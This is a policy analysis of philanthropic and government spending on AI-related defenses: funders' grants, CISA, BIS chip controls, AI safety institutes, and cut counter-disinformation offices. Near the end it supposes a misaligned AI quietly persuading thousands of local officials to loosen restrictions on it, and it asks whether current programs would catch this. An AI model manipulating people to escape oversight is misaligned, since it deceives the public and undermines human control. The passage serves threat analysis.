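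The track totals don't show which defenses the money funds. Jaan Tallinn, who funded $34.10 million of the round, has published priorities that lean toward compute governance, including certification of data centers, off-switches and controls built into hardware. He also favors labeling requirements and AI that assists human intelligence. Someone would have to sort the 115 grants by hand, as was done for the 2025 round, before any of the $63.13 million total for 2026 could be counted toward chokepoint defenses or information resilience.

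Moskovitz provided the remaining $29.03 million, or 46 percent. He also promised Lightcone Commons about $5 million for its first round, according to its launch announcement. Since his fortune also funds Coefficient, there are fewer independent sources of money than listed funders. If he and his advisers have a blind spot, it could affect several organizations at once.

Other funders with broad remits add to the money not assigned to either category. Astralis Foundation, which supports AI safety and governance in Asia and Europe, had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August and planned to reach about $100 million. Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund with a €50 million pledge. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biological weapons and the gradual effects of AI on social behavior. The last of these could include persuasion, but the fund's published terms set no share for any subject.

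The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, lists eight grants worth $7.08 million for 2025. It also pays online creators to make content about AI safety. Although this money goes to media, it funds advocacy about AI and doesn't help people resist manipulation, so it shouldn't be counted as information resilience.

Manifund's table adds up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total. Both totals count some money twice, and the 2026 total mixes grants already made with plans and guesses, so they are useful mainly for scale. However much private donors spend on AI persuasion, it is a small part of a budget that goes mostly to shared safety work.

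### Small programs for better reasoning

The Future of Life Foundation, which is separate from the Future of Life Institute, has directly funded work on epistemics. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered participants $25,000 to $50,000 each for 12 weeks of work on AI tools that help people understand complicated situations and coordinate. At those rates, stipends for a class of 30 would cost $750,000 to $1.5 million, excluding office space and staff. The foundation argued that such tools could be decisive in averting existential risk. The fellowship therefore qualifies for the narrow count, but only for the maximum figure, because its tools are meant to improve judgment generally.

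FLF also ran a competition in 2026 for methods of using AI to build reliable, reusable collections of evidence. The foundation set aside about $200,000 and had awarded more than that by October 1. It asked entrants to test their methods on three disputes: the origin of COVID-19, whether the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are healthy.

In the COVID case, six statistical analyses of the same evidence gave answers that differed by 23 orders of magnitude. A tool that showed which assumptions produced the gap would help honest readers and make it harder for a propagandist to hide a weak assumption in a long argument. The top prize was $50,000, and FLF estimated a 75 percent chance that a winner at that level would be offered further paid work.

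The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, and the Cosmos Institute have a $1 million grant program for open-source AI that presents counterarguments, prompts users to check evidence and preserves a diversity of views (FIRE, 2025). Most grants would be between $1,000 and $10,000, for prototypes that a team can finish in 90 days. Part of the $1 million is computing credits rather than cash.

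FIRE says it fears that AI will become a hidden censor and weaken people's judgment. This is a concern about manipulation, but FIRE's announcement contains no argument about catastrophe, so the program belongs only in the wide count.

### Journalism and democracy foundations

The wide count also includes much larger sums from foundations that support journalism and democracy for their own sake. The Knight and MacArthur foundations led Press Forward, a coalition that funds local news in the United States, which began in September 2023 with pledges of more than $500 million over five years. That averages about $100 million a year, more than ten times what Coefficient had planned for its entire call on forecasting and reasoning.

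Almost all of this is general support that helps newsrooms pay reporters and stay in business, so the total measures what these philanthropists have pledged to local news, not what they spend to resist manipulation by machines.

In 2019 the Knight Foundation promised $300 million over five years for local news and announced about $50 million for research on how technology was changing democracy. The research grants are much closer to epistemic security than the newsroom support is. They predate today's chatbots, so they show a longstanding interest in the subject but not how funding has responded to current AI.

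Humanity AI is the clearest AI-related commitment among these foundations. Ten of them, led by MacArthur and Omidyar Network, announced it in October 2025 and pledged $500 million over five years. It covers democracy, education, culture, work and security. An equal split would give democracy about $20 million a year, but nothing requires one. A democracy grant might also pay for public consultation on AI laws instead of defense against persuasion. The pledge therefore belongs in a mixed category until the individual grants are known.

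Both coalitions combine a shared pool with grants that member foundations make themselves, so a MacArthur grant to a newsroom may be counted in both MacArthur's accounts and the Press Forward total. The headline amounts are multi-year pledges made at launch, so they don't measure how much any newsroom or research group has received.

### The figures by funder

The amounts in the table shouldn't be added together, because they cover different years, some are promises or plans, and some of the money passes through more than one funder. "Unsorted" means the published total combines different kinds of defense or shared safety work. Wide-count entries are marked.

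| Funder | Category | Year | Amount | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI | Mostly shared safety spending | 2024 | $168M | Funder's own total of commitments |
| | | 2025 | $351M | Funder's own total; the database gives others |
| | | 2026 | Over $1B | Projection in September |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | Unsorted; much may be protection after a release | 2024 | $30M | Funder's own total |
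| | | 2025 | $65M | Funder's own total |
| | | 2026 | Over $150M | Funder's total to early September |
| Coefficient Giving, forecasting and reasoning call | Information resilience, maximum only | 2026 | $8M to $10M | Original plan, later reduced; amount awarded unknown |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Unsorted | 2026 | Over $130M | In preparation in June; no grant list by November 1 |
| Longview Philanthropy, all AI | Unsorted | 2025 | $60M | Manifund's figure, from a staff member's post |
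| Longview Philanthropy, chip controls | Compute governance | Undated | $2M to $10M | Planned |
| Macroscopic, all areas | Unsorted, including "reason and democracy" | 2026 | Up to $100M | Planned; no figure by subject |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Unsorted | 2026 | $63.13M | Recommended; already revised once |
| Future of Life Foundation, fellowship | Information resilience, maximum only | 2025 | $0.75M to $1.5M | Calculated from stipends for 30 fellows |
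| FLF, competition | Information resilience, maximum only | 2026 | Over $0.2M | Awarded |
| FIRE and Cosmos Institute | Information resilience, wide count | 2025 | $1M | Pledge of cash and computing credits |
| Press Forward | General support for journalism, wide count | 2023 to 2028 | Over $500M | Launch pledge |
| Humanity AI | AI-related but unsorted, wide count | From 2025, over five years | $500M | Launch pledge |

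## What governments spend on biosecurity screening, cyber defense and chip controls

Governments spend far more than philanthropists on at least one of these defenses. Congress gave the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) $2.6 billion for fiscal year 2026, more than Manifund's 2026 total for all the private AI safety funders it lists. But governments budget by agency and program, which rarely shows how much of the money is spent guarding against AI. Analysts have to estimate that share, and for the largest agencies the estimate can matter more than the budget itself.

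US fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026, but Congress has not finished its spending bills. Agencies were running at largely fiscal 2026 levels until December 11, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) adds that the White House budget office has prepared for an extension to March 31. The 2026 figures are therefore the latest enacted ones and a fair guide to current spending, while the 2027 figures are only requests and proposals.

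### Synthesis screening and the hidden cost of mandates

The US government also helps test how well DNA synthesis screening works. In August 2025, NIST, the federal standards agency, began a monthly exercise with three partners: SecureDNA, the research nonprofit MITRE, and IBBIS, an international biosecurity group. Each partner holds a set of 1,000 genetic sequences. A good screening system should flag 200 and pass another 200, and the other 600 are ungraded. DNA suppliers mark every sequence "flag" or "no flag" and return their answers for scoring. NIST then receives the results without the suppliers' names.

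NIST's screening work probably costs little, since it takes a data set and some staff time. NIST works with its partners through cooperative research agreements, under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but not cash, so there is no grant to look up. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists $843.9 million for the agency's laboratory programs in fiscal 2026 and gives no separate amount for screening.

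Some larger biological budgets fund detection and preparedness rather than screening. For fiscal 2026, Congress moved programs from a Homeland Security office for countering weapons of mass destruction to other parts of the department. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) lists $84 million for a Biological Support Program and $57 million for work that includes a biosurveillance center, which watches for outbreaks. Both amounts belong outside the chokepoint count, with spending on respirators and clean indoor air.

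Most of the cost of screening falls on the companies that sell DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the years after researchers chemically synthesized poliovirus in 2002. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily. The government later put pressure on buyers. Under a 2024 federal framework, researchers who spend federal life sciences money should buy only from suppliers that follow its screening rules (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*). This gives companies that want to sell to American universities a reason to screen, even though the government doesn't pay them to do it. Eurofins Genomics' notice to its customers, *US Framework for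 Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, lists the work involved: checking sequences, checking the customers who order dangerous ones, and securing, reporting and storing data.

For example, suppose a DNA supplier handles 200,000 orders a year and spends $3 checking each one. If the government paid for the checks, its budget would show $600,000 for synthesis screening. If the government instead requires the supplier to pay, the supplier raises its prices to recover the $600,000, and the public budget shows nothing for the same protection. Taxpayers may still pay part of the cost, because a laboratory that buys DNA with a federal grant pays the higher price, but its accounts record the extra $3 as research supplies.

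A broader screening mandate would add more spending that doesn't appear in government budgets. The 2024 framework covers only purchases made with federal money. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every supplier selling to US customers to screen orders. The bill would also set up audits and adversarial tests, in which testers try to get a dangerous order past the screen. The government might pay for some of that oversight, but suppliers would still pay for the routine checks. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), from scientists and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening.

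Europe may also require screening. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports screening rules, reported in January that the European Commission had put screening into a biotechnology bill and that the British government would consider a mandate. Suppliers would pay for most of the screening there too. A complete count of government spending would still have to include what the UK and the EU spend on standards, tests and inspections, excluding pandemic preparedness.

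An analyst could estimate the missing private spending by multiplying the number of orders by the cost of a check, if suppliers disclosed both. Rules that require online platforms to police manipulation also impose private costs that go uncounted, so correcting only for the biology mandates would bias the comparison.

Governments now work on screening partly because of AI. AEI notes that the administration's AI Action Plan presents screening as a safeguard while AI changes the risks. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have NIST study screening tools and develop standards for risks in engineering biology, including those that involve AI. New federal spending on screening can therefore count in full toward the narrow maximum, while work that began before officials worried about AI belongs only in the wide count.

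### CISA's budget and its cuts

CISA helps federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure companies protect their networks. According to the Congressional Research Service, its budget fell from $2.873 billion in fiscal 2025 to $2.605 billion in fiscal 2026, a cut of 9 percent. The administration requested $2.487 billion for fiscal 2027, including $44 million for research that it wants to transfer to CISA from another office. Nearly all of that research is on weapons of mass destruction. The request is $118 million below the 2026 level, or $162 million below without the research money.

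News outlets have reported different sizes for the same proposed cut to CISA's budget. Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) gives $700 million in program cuts, or about $360 million after transfers and other adjustments. Cybersecurity Dive gives $386 million, measured from fiscal 2025. The new request is $109 million higher than the administration's request a year earlier. The figures differ partly because the administration published the request 27 days before Congress settled the 2026 budget. House Republicans have since proposed $2.4 billion, which Democrats call a $250 million cut, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*.

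CISA's staff has shrunk faster than its budget. It had 3,395 employees at the end of fiscal 2024 and 2,285 at the end of March 2026, a drop of about a third. The fiscal 2026 bill set aside $20 million to fill critical positions, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY26 Homeland Security Bill Summary*. Until CISA fills those jobs, it can probably provide less defense than its budget suggests.

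Cybersecurity Dive reports that the administration's proposed cuts include $19.3 million from a program of penetration tests, in which authorized experts try to break into an organization's network and report the weaknesses they find. CISA expects this to reduce testing by about 60 percent, or as many as 240 tests. Those figures imply that the program now runs about 400 tests a year and that the cut would save roughly $80,000 per canceled test. A water utility that loses its test could go without one or hire a private firm, which would move the cost out of the public budget.

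The administration would also cut 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities, and three-quarters of the money for CyberSentry, which runs intrusion sensors on infrastructure networks. It would add $66 million for purchases under a program that protects federal networks.

Part of CISA's budget pays for work unrelated to networks. The administration wants to eliminate 223 positions in chemical facility inspection, 63 in bombing prevention and school safety, and a 14-person election security program. The $2.6 billion is therefore an upper limit on what CISA spends on cyber hardening, although other agencies also spend money to secure their own networks.

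CISA's budget categories, such as operations, procurement and research, don't show how much of the money concerns AI. All of CISA's cyber hardening belongs in the wide count, but without a program that names AI catastrophe as a reason, the narrow minimum is zero. Assigning AI a token share instead could distort the comparison, because even 1 percent of CISA's budget is $26 million, more than the $15.9 million in grants that Coefficient's Forecasting Fund made in 2025.

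Searching the budget for "AI" can turn up items that have little to do with defending against it. For example, the Homeland Security request would cut $33 million from the department's AI Corps and solution development staff, who are mainly specialists helping the department use AI.

The AI Cyber Challenge is a better example of public spending on AI for defense. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran this contest from 2023 to August 2025, and teams competed to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. This is cyber hardening, but the cost of a finished prize contest doesn't measure annual spending, and most of that cost falls before fiscal 2026.

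### Chip controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive technology and investigates illegal shipments. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, BIS requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to trade lawyer Olga Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026).

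Most of the increase would go to enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress, bureau head Jeffrey Kessler (2026) requested $301 million and 669 positions for the enforcement unit, up from $122 million and 299 positions in 2026. The number of enforcement officials posted abroad would rise from 25 to 65. Kessler said his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

Congress may not approve the full request. A year earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for $303 million and 830 positions in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) and received 78 percent of the money. Money alone doesn't guarantee enforcement either. In July 2026, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) wrote to Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about reports that the bureau had stopped issuing export licenses on time.

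Lutnick argues that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is plausible in a good year. Kessler reports that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But a few large cases can dominate the total, such as a recent $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. A count of defense spending should use the budget before fines, because an investigation costs the same whether or not it leads to a fine. The budget leaves out chip companies' compliance costs and the sales they lose because of the controls.

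Much of the bureau's work has little to do with AI. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and that the most recent increases went mainly to controls on Russia and a new office for technology supply chains. Kessler says that office is now concentrating on a rule about foreign technology in cars. The 2027 request also includes $20 million more for Section 232 investigations, which can lead to tariffs on imports such as steel and lumber.

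The four cases in Kessler's testimony allow a rough estimate of the AI share of enforcement. One involves equipment for making chips, another involves software for designing them, and a third involves microelectronics and automotive software. The fourth involves servers with advanced chips that three people allegedly diverted through Southeast Asia. Only the server case clearly concerns finished AI chips, but the equipment and design cases also count as compute governance if the products help a country make such chips. By this method, between a quarter and three-quarters of the $122 million enforcement budget, or about $30 million to $90 million, goes to compute governance.

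This estimate is weak because Kessler presumably chose prominent cases, and the number of cases doesn't measure the hours agents spent on each. The estimate also leaves out the staff who review chip license applications. Still, it is more realistic than counting the bureau's whole budget.

The motive for the spending is also uncertain. Kessler defends it as a matter of national and economic security and doesn't mention AI catastrophe, so the narrow minimum is zero. An analyst who thinks a hostile government's use of advanced AI could lead to catastrophe could include up to $90 million in the narrow maximum.

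Technology that verifies a chip's location could do some of the work of officials posted abroad, who check whether shipments reached their stated buyers. Kessler's request covers agents, engineers and trade investigators, but he doesn't mention money for location technology. Another agency could fund research on it, and that money would belong in the chokepoint minimum with Longview's planned $2 million to $10 million for chip controls.

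### The AI institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office all work directly on AI, so the AI share of their spending is easier to estimate. Most of their safety work counts as shared safety spending.

The British institute has the largest known budget of the three. DSIT (2025), the UK's science and technology department, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million ($78 million at $1.30 to the pound) for each of the next four years. The department says the money is to maintain current operations, but a flat budget will buy less each year as prices rise. The department treats these figures as a guide and can move money between years.

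Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the institute's job as studying what advanced AI can do and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. The institute also funds outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000 for work on subjects such as misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. Some of the institute's own research concerns AI persuasion, and an analyst with a budget for each project could reclassify that spending as information resilience.

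CAISI is much smaller, and its current budget is uncertain. Gates and Szakal give $11.0 million as its starting point and $28.0 million as the request for fiscal 2027. The explanatory statement for the 2026 spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, allows "up to" $10 million, out of at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. IFP, a think tank, puts the budget at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million government loan that covers two years.

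IFP also calculated that even a limited version of CAISI's assigned work, running basic evaluations and setting baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year. The 2027 request would just cover that, but it would also cut laboratory programs at NIST, which houses CAISI, by $115 million.

CAISI's planned work includes testing commercial AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and analyzing advanced Chinese models. Gates and Szakal don't mention persuasion in their summary of this work. The tests are shared safety spending, but they target the same dangers as chokepoint defenses. CAISI's job also includes promoting American AI abroad, which isn't safety spending.

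The EU AI Office has more than 140 employees, and just over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission lists five other units, including ones for robotics, health and innovation policy. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employ 71 people, and that the Commission expects about 40 more positions across the two in 2027. Even with those positions, the two units would have fewer than the 160 people that the group Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, a figure cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

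These numbers imply a rough cost of at least €4 million a year for the safety unit, and up to about €11 million with the regulation unit included. This assumes that each position costs €100,000 to €150,000 a year, which is not a published rate.

### Narrow and wide figures

The narrow and wide columns use the latest budgets, not budget requests. Most of the 2026 figures are appropriations, which let an agency spend money but don't show how much it has paid out.

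| Budget | Latest budget | Latest request or plan | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chokepoint defense** | | | | |
| Synthesis screening, US | Part of NIST's $843.9M for laboratories; screening share unknown | Part of $729.2M | Unknown; new work qualifies for the maximum | Unknown; suppliers' costs are extra |
| Synthesis screening, UK and EU | Not estimated | Possible mandates | Not estimated | Not estimated |
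| CISA | $2.605B, fiscal 2026 | $2.487B, fiscal 2027 | $0 minimum; each 1% assigned to AI adds $26M | Up to $2.6B |
| BIS | $235M, including $122M for enforcement, fiscal 2026 | $450M, including $301M for enforcement, fiscal 2027 | $0 to $90M | $30M to $90M for enforcement of chip controls |
| **Shared safety spending** | | | | |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60M, 2026/27 | £60M a year to 2029/30 | £60M | £60M |
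| CAISI | $11M, or about $15M with the loan, fiscal 2026 | $28M, fiscal 2027 | Up to $15M | Up to $15M |
| EU AI Office, safety and regulation units | 71 staff | About 40 more positions in 2027 | €4M to €11M, from assumed staff costs | €4M to €11M |

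## What governments spend on counter-influence and information resilience

Since late 2024 the US government has closed or scaled back nearly all of the offices it built to counter foreign influence campaigns. Their known budgets were small next to CISA's $2.6 billion. The largest, for the State Department's office, was about $61 million a year. The budgets of two others, at the FBI and in the intelligence community, are unknown, so the total cut cannot be calculated reliably.

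### The State Department's Global Engagement Center

President Obama set up the Global Engagement Center in March 2016 to counter terrorist messaging abroad. That December, Congress widened its job to exposing and countering foreign propaganda and disinformation that threatened US national security. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Global Engagement Center* (2022) puts the center's fiscal 2020 budget at $74.26 million, of which Congress had appropriated $60 million. The center spent $16.2 million that year on analytics, research and technology. Of its 167 staff, 117 were contractors.

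Much of this work helped people outside the United States. For example, a 2020 report gave foreign governments, journalists and researchers details of the methods and sources Russia used to spread propaganda. The inspectors praised that report but also found that the center managed its contractors poorly and did too little strategic planning. The center's budget is therefore a weak guide to how much protection it provided.

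The 2016 law authorized the center for eight years. Congress dropped an extension from a spending bill, and the center, which had an annual budget of $61 million and a staff of around 120, closed on December 23, 2024, according to a news report carried by Black Belt News Network. The department moved the work to a new office, Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office on April 16, 2025, and the department put roughly 40 employees on paid leave, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

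According to Kyiv Post, Rubio said the office cost more than $50 million a year. The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet, puts the savings at $65 million a year. Both figures refer to roughly the same money as the center's $61 million, so adding the 2024 and 2025 closures together would count it twice.

### The FBI task force and the intelligence center

The FBI formed its Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017 in response to Russia's campaign during the 2016 election. After the 2018 midterms, the bureau extended the task force's work to China, Iran and other adversaries, and elections became a small part of that work, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice's Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024). On February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered the task force to disband.

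Bondi wrote in her memo, quoted by Latin Times, that she wanted to "free resources to address more pressing priorities". The order may therefore not have saved any money, since the FBI could assign the same agents to other cases. It should still count as a loss for information resilience, because an agent moved to drug trafficking cases, for example, no longer looks for covert propaganda.

In 2019 Congress created the Foreign Malign Influence Center to bring together what intelligence agencies knew about foreign influence campaigns. The center is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would reduce the center and merge its core functions into other operations. ODNI said that reorganizing the whole office would save more than $700 million a year, but the center's share of those savings is unknown.

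By law the center lasts until the end of 2028, but Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said Gabbard was ending it "in all but name", according to Newsday. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* describes the center as the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign states' interference in American institutions, elections and society. Some of its work may continue elsewhere.

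### CISA's election work

CISA's programs to address election misinformation or foreign propaganda were much smaller than *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025) suggests. The article describes a proposed $491 million cut at the agency as a cut to those programs. The election security program, which included the misinformation work, accounted for about $40 million of the proposed cuts, according to Federal News Network (2025). Brandon Wales, CISA's former executive director, told a House hearing that the misinformation work alone cost less than $2 million when the agency last checked. That is at most 0.4 percent of the $491 million.

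In February 2025, CISA put on leave its staff who worked on foreign disinformation and ten regional election security advisers, according to Michigan Public's *Efforts to fight foreign influence and protect elections in question under Trump* (2025). It then stopped funding a center that sent free threat warnings to state and local election offices. Democracy Docket's *Trump Administration Proposes More Drastic Election Security Cuts* reports that this was part of a $10 million cut.

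The retreat had already begun under President Biden, so a comparison that starts in January 2025 would miss its beginning. CyberScoop notes that CISA had stopped talking to social media companies about election misinformation during his presidency. ProPublica found that his administration backed away from a comprehensive effort against disinformation after Republicans accused it of trying to stifle dissent.

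Congress has tried to reverse part of the cut. The administration requested no election security money for fiscal 2026, but Congress provided $39.61 million, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Padilla and Morelle (2026), senior Democrats on the committees that oversee federal elections, wrote in a September 2 letter that none of it had reached the center that sends the warnings. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* that the center now offers limited services to paying members. The Department of Homeland Security did not immediately respond to her request for comment. The $39.61 million therefore can't be counted as already spent.

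Most of the money for CISA's election security program wouldn't pay for information resilience. In 2023 and 2024, CISA carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and nearly 1,300 physical security assessments for election officials. The cybersecurity assessments count as cyber hardening, and the physical ones belong on neither side of the comparison. Only the part of the program that deals with false information counts toward the minimum estimate for information resilience.

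### Research grants and public broadcasting

The National Science Foundation (NSF) began canceling grants for misinformation research and many other subjects on April 18, 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) counts about 430 grants worth $328 million in that first wave. Nearly two dozen were in a group that covered disinformation research, election security, the protection of computer-controlled physical systems, and cybersecurity scholarships.

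The best estimate for misinformation alone comes from Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Its reporter searched the NSF database, found 136 grants worth $93.9 million that the decision might affect, and wrote to every lead researcher. He confirmed from 28 replies and some public posts that the NSF had terminated at least 25 grants worth $24.5 million. Researchers had already spent most of that, so the government could take back only about $7.5 million.

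He then scaled this up to about $30 million by assuming that the researchers who didn't reply had lost their grants at a similar rate. Their rate may have been lower, because people who had just lost a grant had more reason to reply. The $7.5 million is therefore a firm minimum for the first wave, and $30 million is better treated as a high estimate. Later waves added to the losses, and by mid-May 2025 the NSF had canceled more than 1,400 grants worth over $1 billion in all. Most of these related to diversity, but Myers reports that scores of them concerned online content. The National Institutes of Health canceled at least a dozen projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories, and the Pentagon cut a social science program that had funded work on Russian propaganda.

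The grants that the NSF will no longer make may matter more than the ones it canceled. Between 2015 and 2024, it awarded 419 grants that mentioned misinformation or disinformation, or about 42 a year. If they averaged about $690,000, like the grants on Indicator's list, the NSF was committing roughly $29 million a year to the subject. That estimate is probably too high, because a keyword search also finds projects that barely touch on misinformation. For example, one of the terminated grants used the word in its summary but funded teaching materials about AI.

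Ross (2026) reports in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* that new NSF grants of every kind had dropped to very low numbers by May 2026. Ross also describes the NSF's suspension of 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, but the agency's complaint was about disclosure of foreign funding. Those grants belong in a count of cuts to misinformation research only if they funded work on that subject.

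Public broadcasting lost far more money when the Rescissions Act of 2025 took back about $1.1 billion that Congress had set aside for fiscal 2026 and 2027. Most of that would have gone to the ordinary costs of local stations and their programs, from children's television to classical music, so it belongs only in the wide count. Including it makes the loss of information resilience spending look several times larger than the counter-influence office closures alone would.

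### The dispute over censorship

The officials who made these cuts justified most of them as protecting free speech. Rubio said his department's office had spent millions of dollars to "silence and censor the voices of Americans". Gabbard said the previous administration had used the intelligence center to justify suppressing free speech. The NSF announced that it would not support anti-misinformation research that could be used to infringe on Americans' speech rights. In her memo, Bondi wrote of ending "weaponization", with little explanation.

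The complaint has some basis at the State Department. The Global Engagement Center was supposed to look abroad, but it sometimes identified American websites and social media accounts that it said were amplifying misinformation, particularly about the war in Ukraine, according to The Times of Israel's *Accusing it of targeting Americans, Rubio shutters office that tracks disinfo*. A small website named this way could lose advertisers or readers even if no official asks anyone to remove its articles. Ned Price, a former department spokesman, called Rubio's account "deeply misleading" and said the office had focused on foreign operations, mainly Russian ones. Both accounts could be true if the office mostly tracked Russia and occasionally named Americans. Rubio (2025) complains that the successor office opened with the same employees, so he had reason to treat the two as one.

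The FBI passed intelligence about foreign actors to social media companies, which decided for themselves whether an account had broken their rules. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General saw no apparent constitutional problem with sharing information. But a company might feel that it had to comply when the FBI contacted it, and until February 2024 neither the bureau nor the Justice Department had a specific policy to prevent that. The inspectors recommended explaining the new policy to the public and writing a strategy, but did not recommend closing the task force.

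Gabbard also argued that the intelligence center was redundant because other agencies did the same work. That argument was weaker in August 2025 than before February, because the FBI task force and the State Department office no longer existed. As for political bias, the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) points out that the intelligence center had uncovered an Iranian-backed effort against Trump.

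The censorship charge is weakest for the NSF grants. Myers reports that none of the grant summaries the New York Times reviewed called for censoring anything, and that one canceled project studied how to get around censorship in China. Indicator found no study in which researchers appeared to work directly with a platform to remove content. Even if the NSF's concern was how others might use the results, one prominent use has been Community Notes, the system on X that lets users add context to a post instead of having it removed. The Community Notes website quotes several scholars who have held NSF grants.

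### Europe and Taiwan

The American closures do not extend to Europe or Taiwan, where governments have set up several similar bodies since 2015. Any estimate of whether governments as a whole are spending less would have to include those bodies' budgets.

The European Union's diplomatic service has had a team doing counter-influence work since 2015, when it began tracking Russian disinformation. The European Democracy Shield, which the European Commission presented in November 2025, is much broader, covering foreign interference, fact-checking, elections, independent media and media literacy. It is a policy plan without its own budget, so its money has to come from other EU programs. Counting the full budgets of those programs as spending on the Shield would wrongly include money for other purposes, such as film subsidies.

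National agencies are easier to sort:

- France created VIGINUM in 2021 to detect foreign digital interference. All of its spending is counter-influence work.
- Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in 2022, also counters foreign campaigns, but part of its job is to help the public recognize and resist them. That part is closer to media literacy.
- Britain set up its Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019 and renamed it the National Security Online Information Team in 2023. Its work is separate from the government's media literacy programs, so the two need separate lines.
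- In Taiwan, the Justice Ministry's Investigation Bureau opened a research center on "cognitive warfare" in 2024. Nonprofit groups do much of Taiwan's fact-checking, and a count of government budgets would miss what they raise privately.

### Whether these programs could catch an AI acting for itself

Nearly all of these offices look for a foreign government behind a campaign. Suppose a misaligned AI at an American company wanted fewer restrictions on its use. It might write privately to thousands of local officials, offering each helpful advice and slowly gaining their trust. This campaign would involve no foreign government and no false stories in public.

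The FBI task force would probably have missed this, because the bureau required a link to a foreign actor or a proxy before it treated an activity as foreign malign influence. FBI officials called their method "actor-driven", meaning they started with intelligence about a particular foreign actor rather than searching social media for suspicious content. They might have come across the AI if it had paid a front company abroad, but only by mistaking it for someone's agent. The intelligence center relied on the same kind of information about foreign powers.

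The Global Engagement Center's mandate was also limited to propaganda from foreign states and groups. But its software might have detected thousands of automated accounts repeating a message overseas, whoever controlled them. VIGINUM could detect similar activity in France. The 2021 decree that created it covers the artificial or automated mass spread of misleading claims, which is one thing a persuasive AI might do, but only when a foreign state or group is involved. Neither office was designed to monitor private conversations, and most people would not want it to.

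CISA's security tests could stop an AI from breaking into an election office's computers, but not from persuading a clerk to give it the password. Training staff to recognize suspicious requests would help with that.

The usefulness of public education and research depends much less on who is doing the persuading. A Swede who has learned to check where claims come from can check a chatbot's claims as well as Russia's. Among the canceled NSF projects, one at the Rochester Institute of Technology aimed to detect AI-made videos and photos, one at Kent State University studied manipulators who pose as ordinary users, and one by a psychologist at Vanderbilt University was testing how repetition makes people believe lies. A video detector works the same way whether a government or an AI is behind the video. None of the three projects would do much against an assistant that people already trust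 if it misleads them by choosing which true facts to tell them.

The NSF money may therefore have been more useful against the persuasion route than the State Department's larger budget, even though nobody awarded it for that purpose. These programs grew out of worries about foreign states, elections, public health and the press, not AI catastrophe, so the minimum for all of them in the narrow count is zero.

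### Direction of change since 2024

| Jurisdiction and program | Kind of spending | Amount | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| Global Engagement Center and successor | Counter-influence | $61M a year | Ended: center closed December 2024, successor April 2025 |
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Counter-influence | Unknown | Ended February 2025; staff may have moved to other work |
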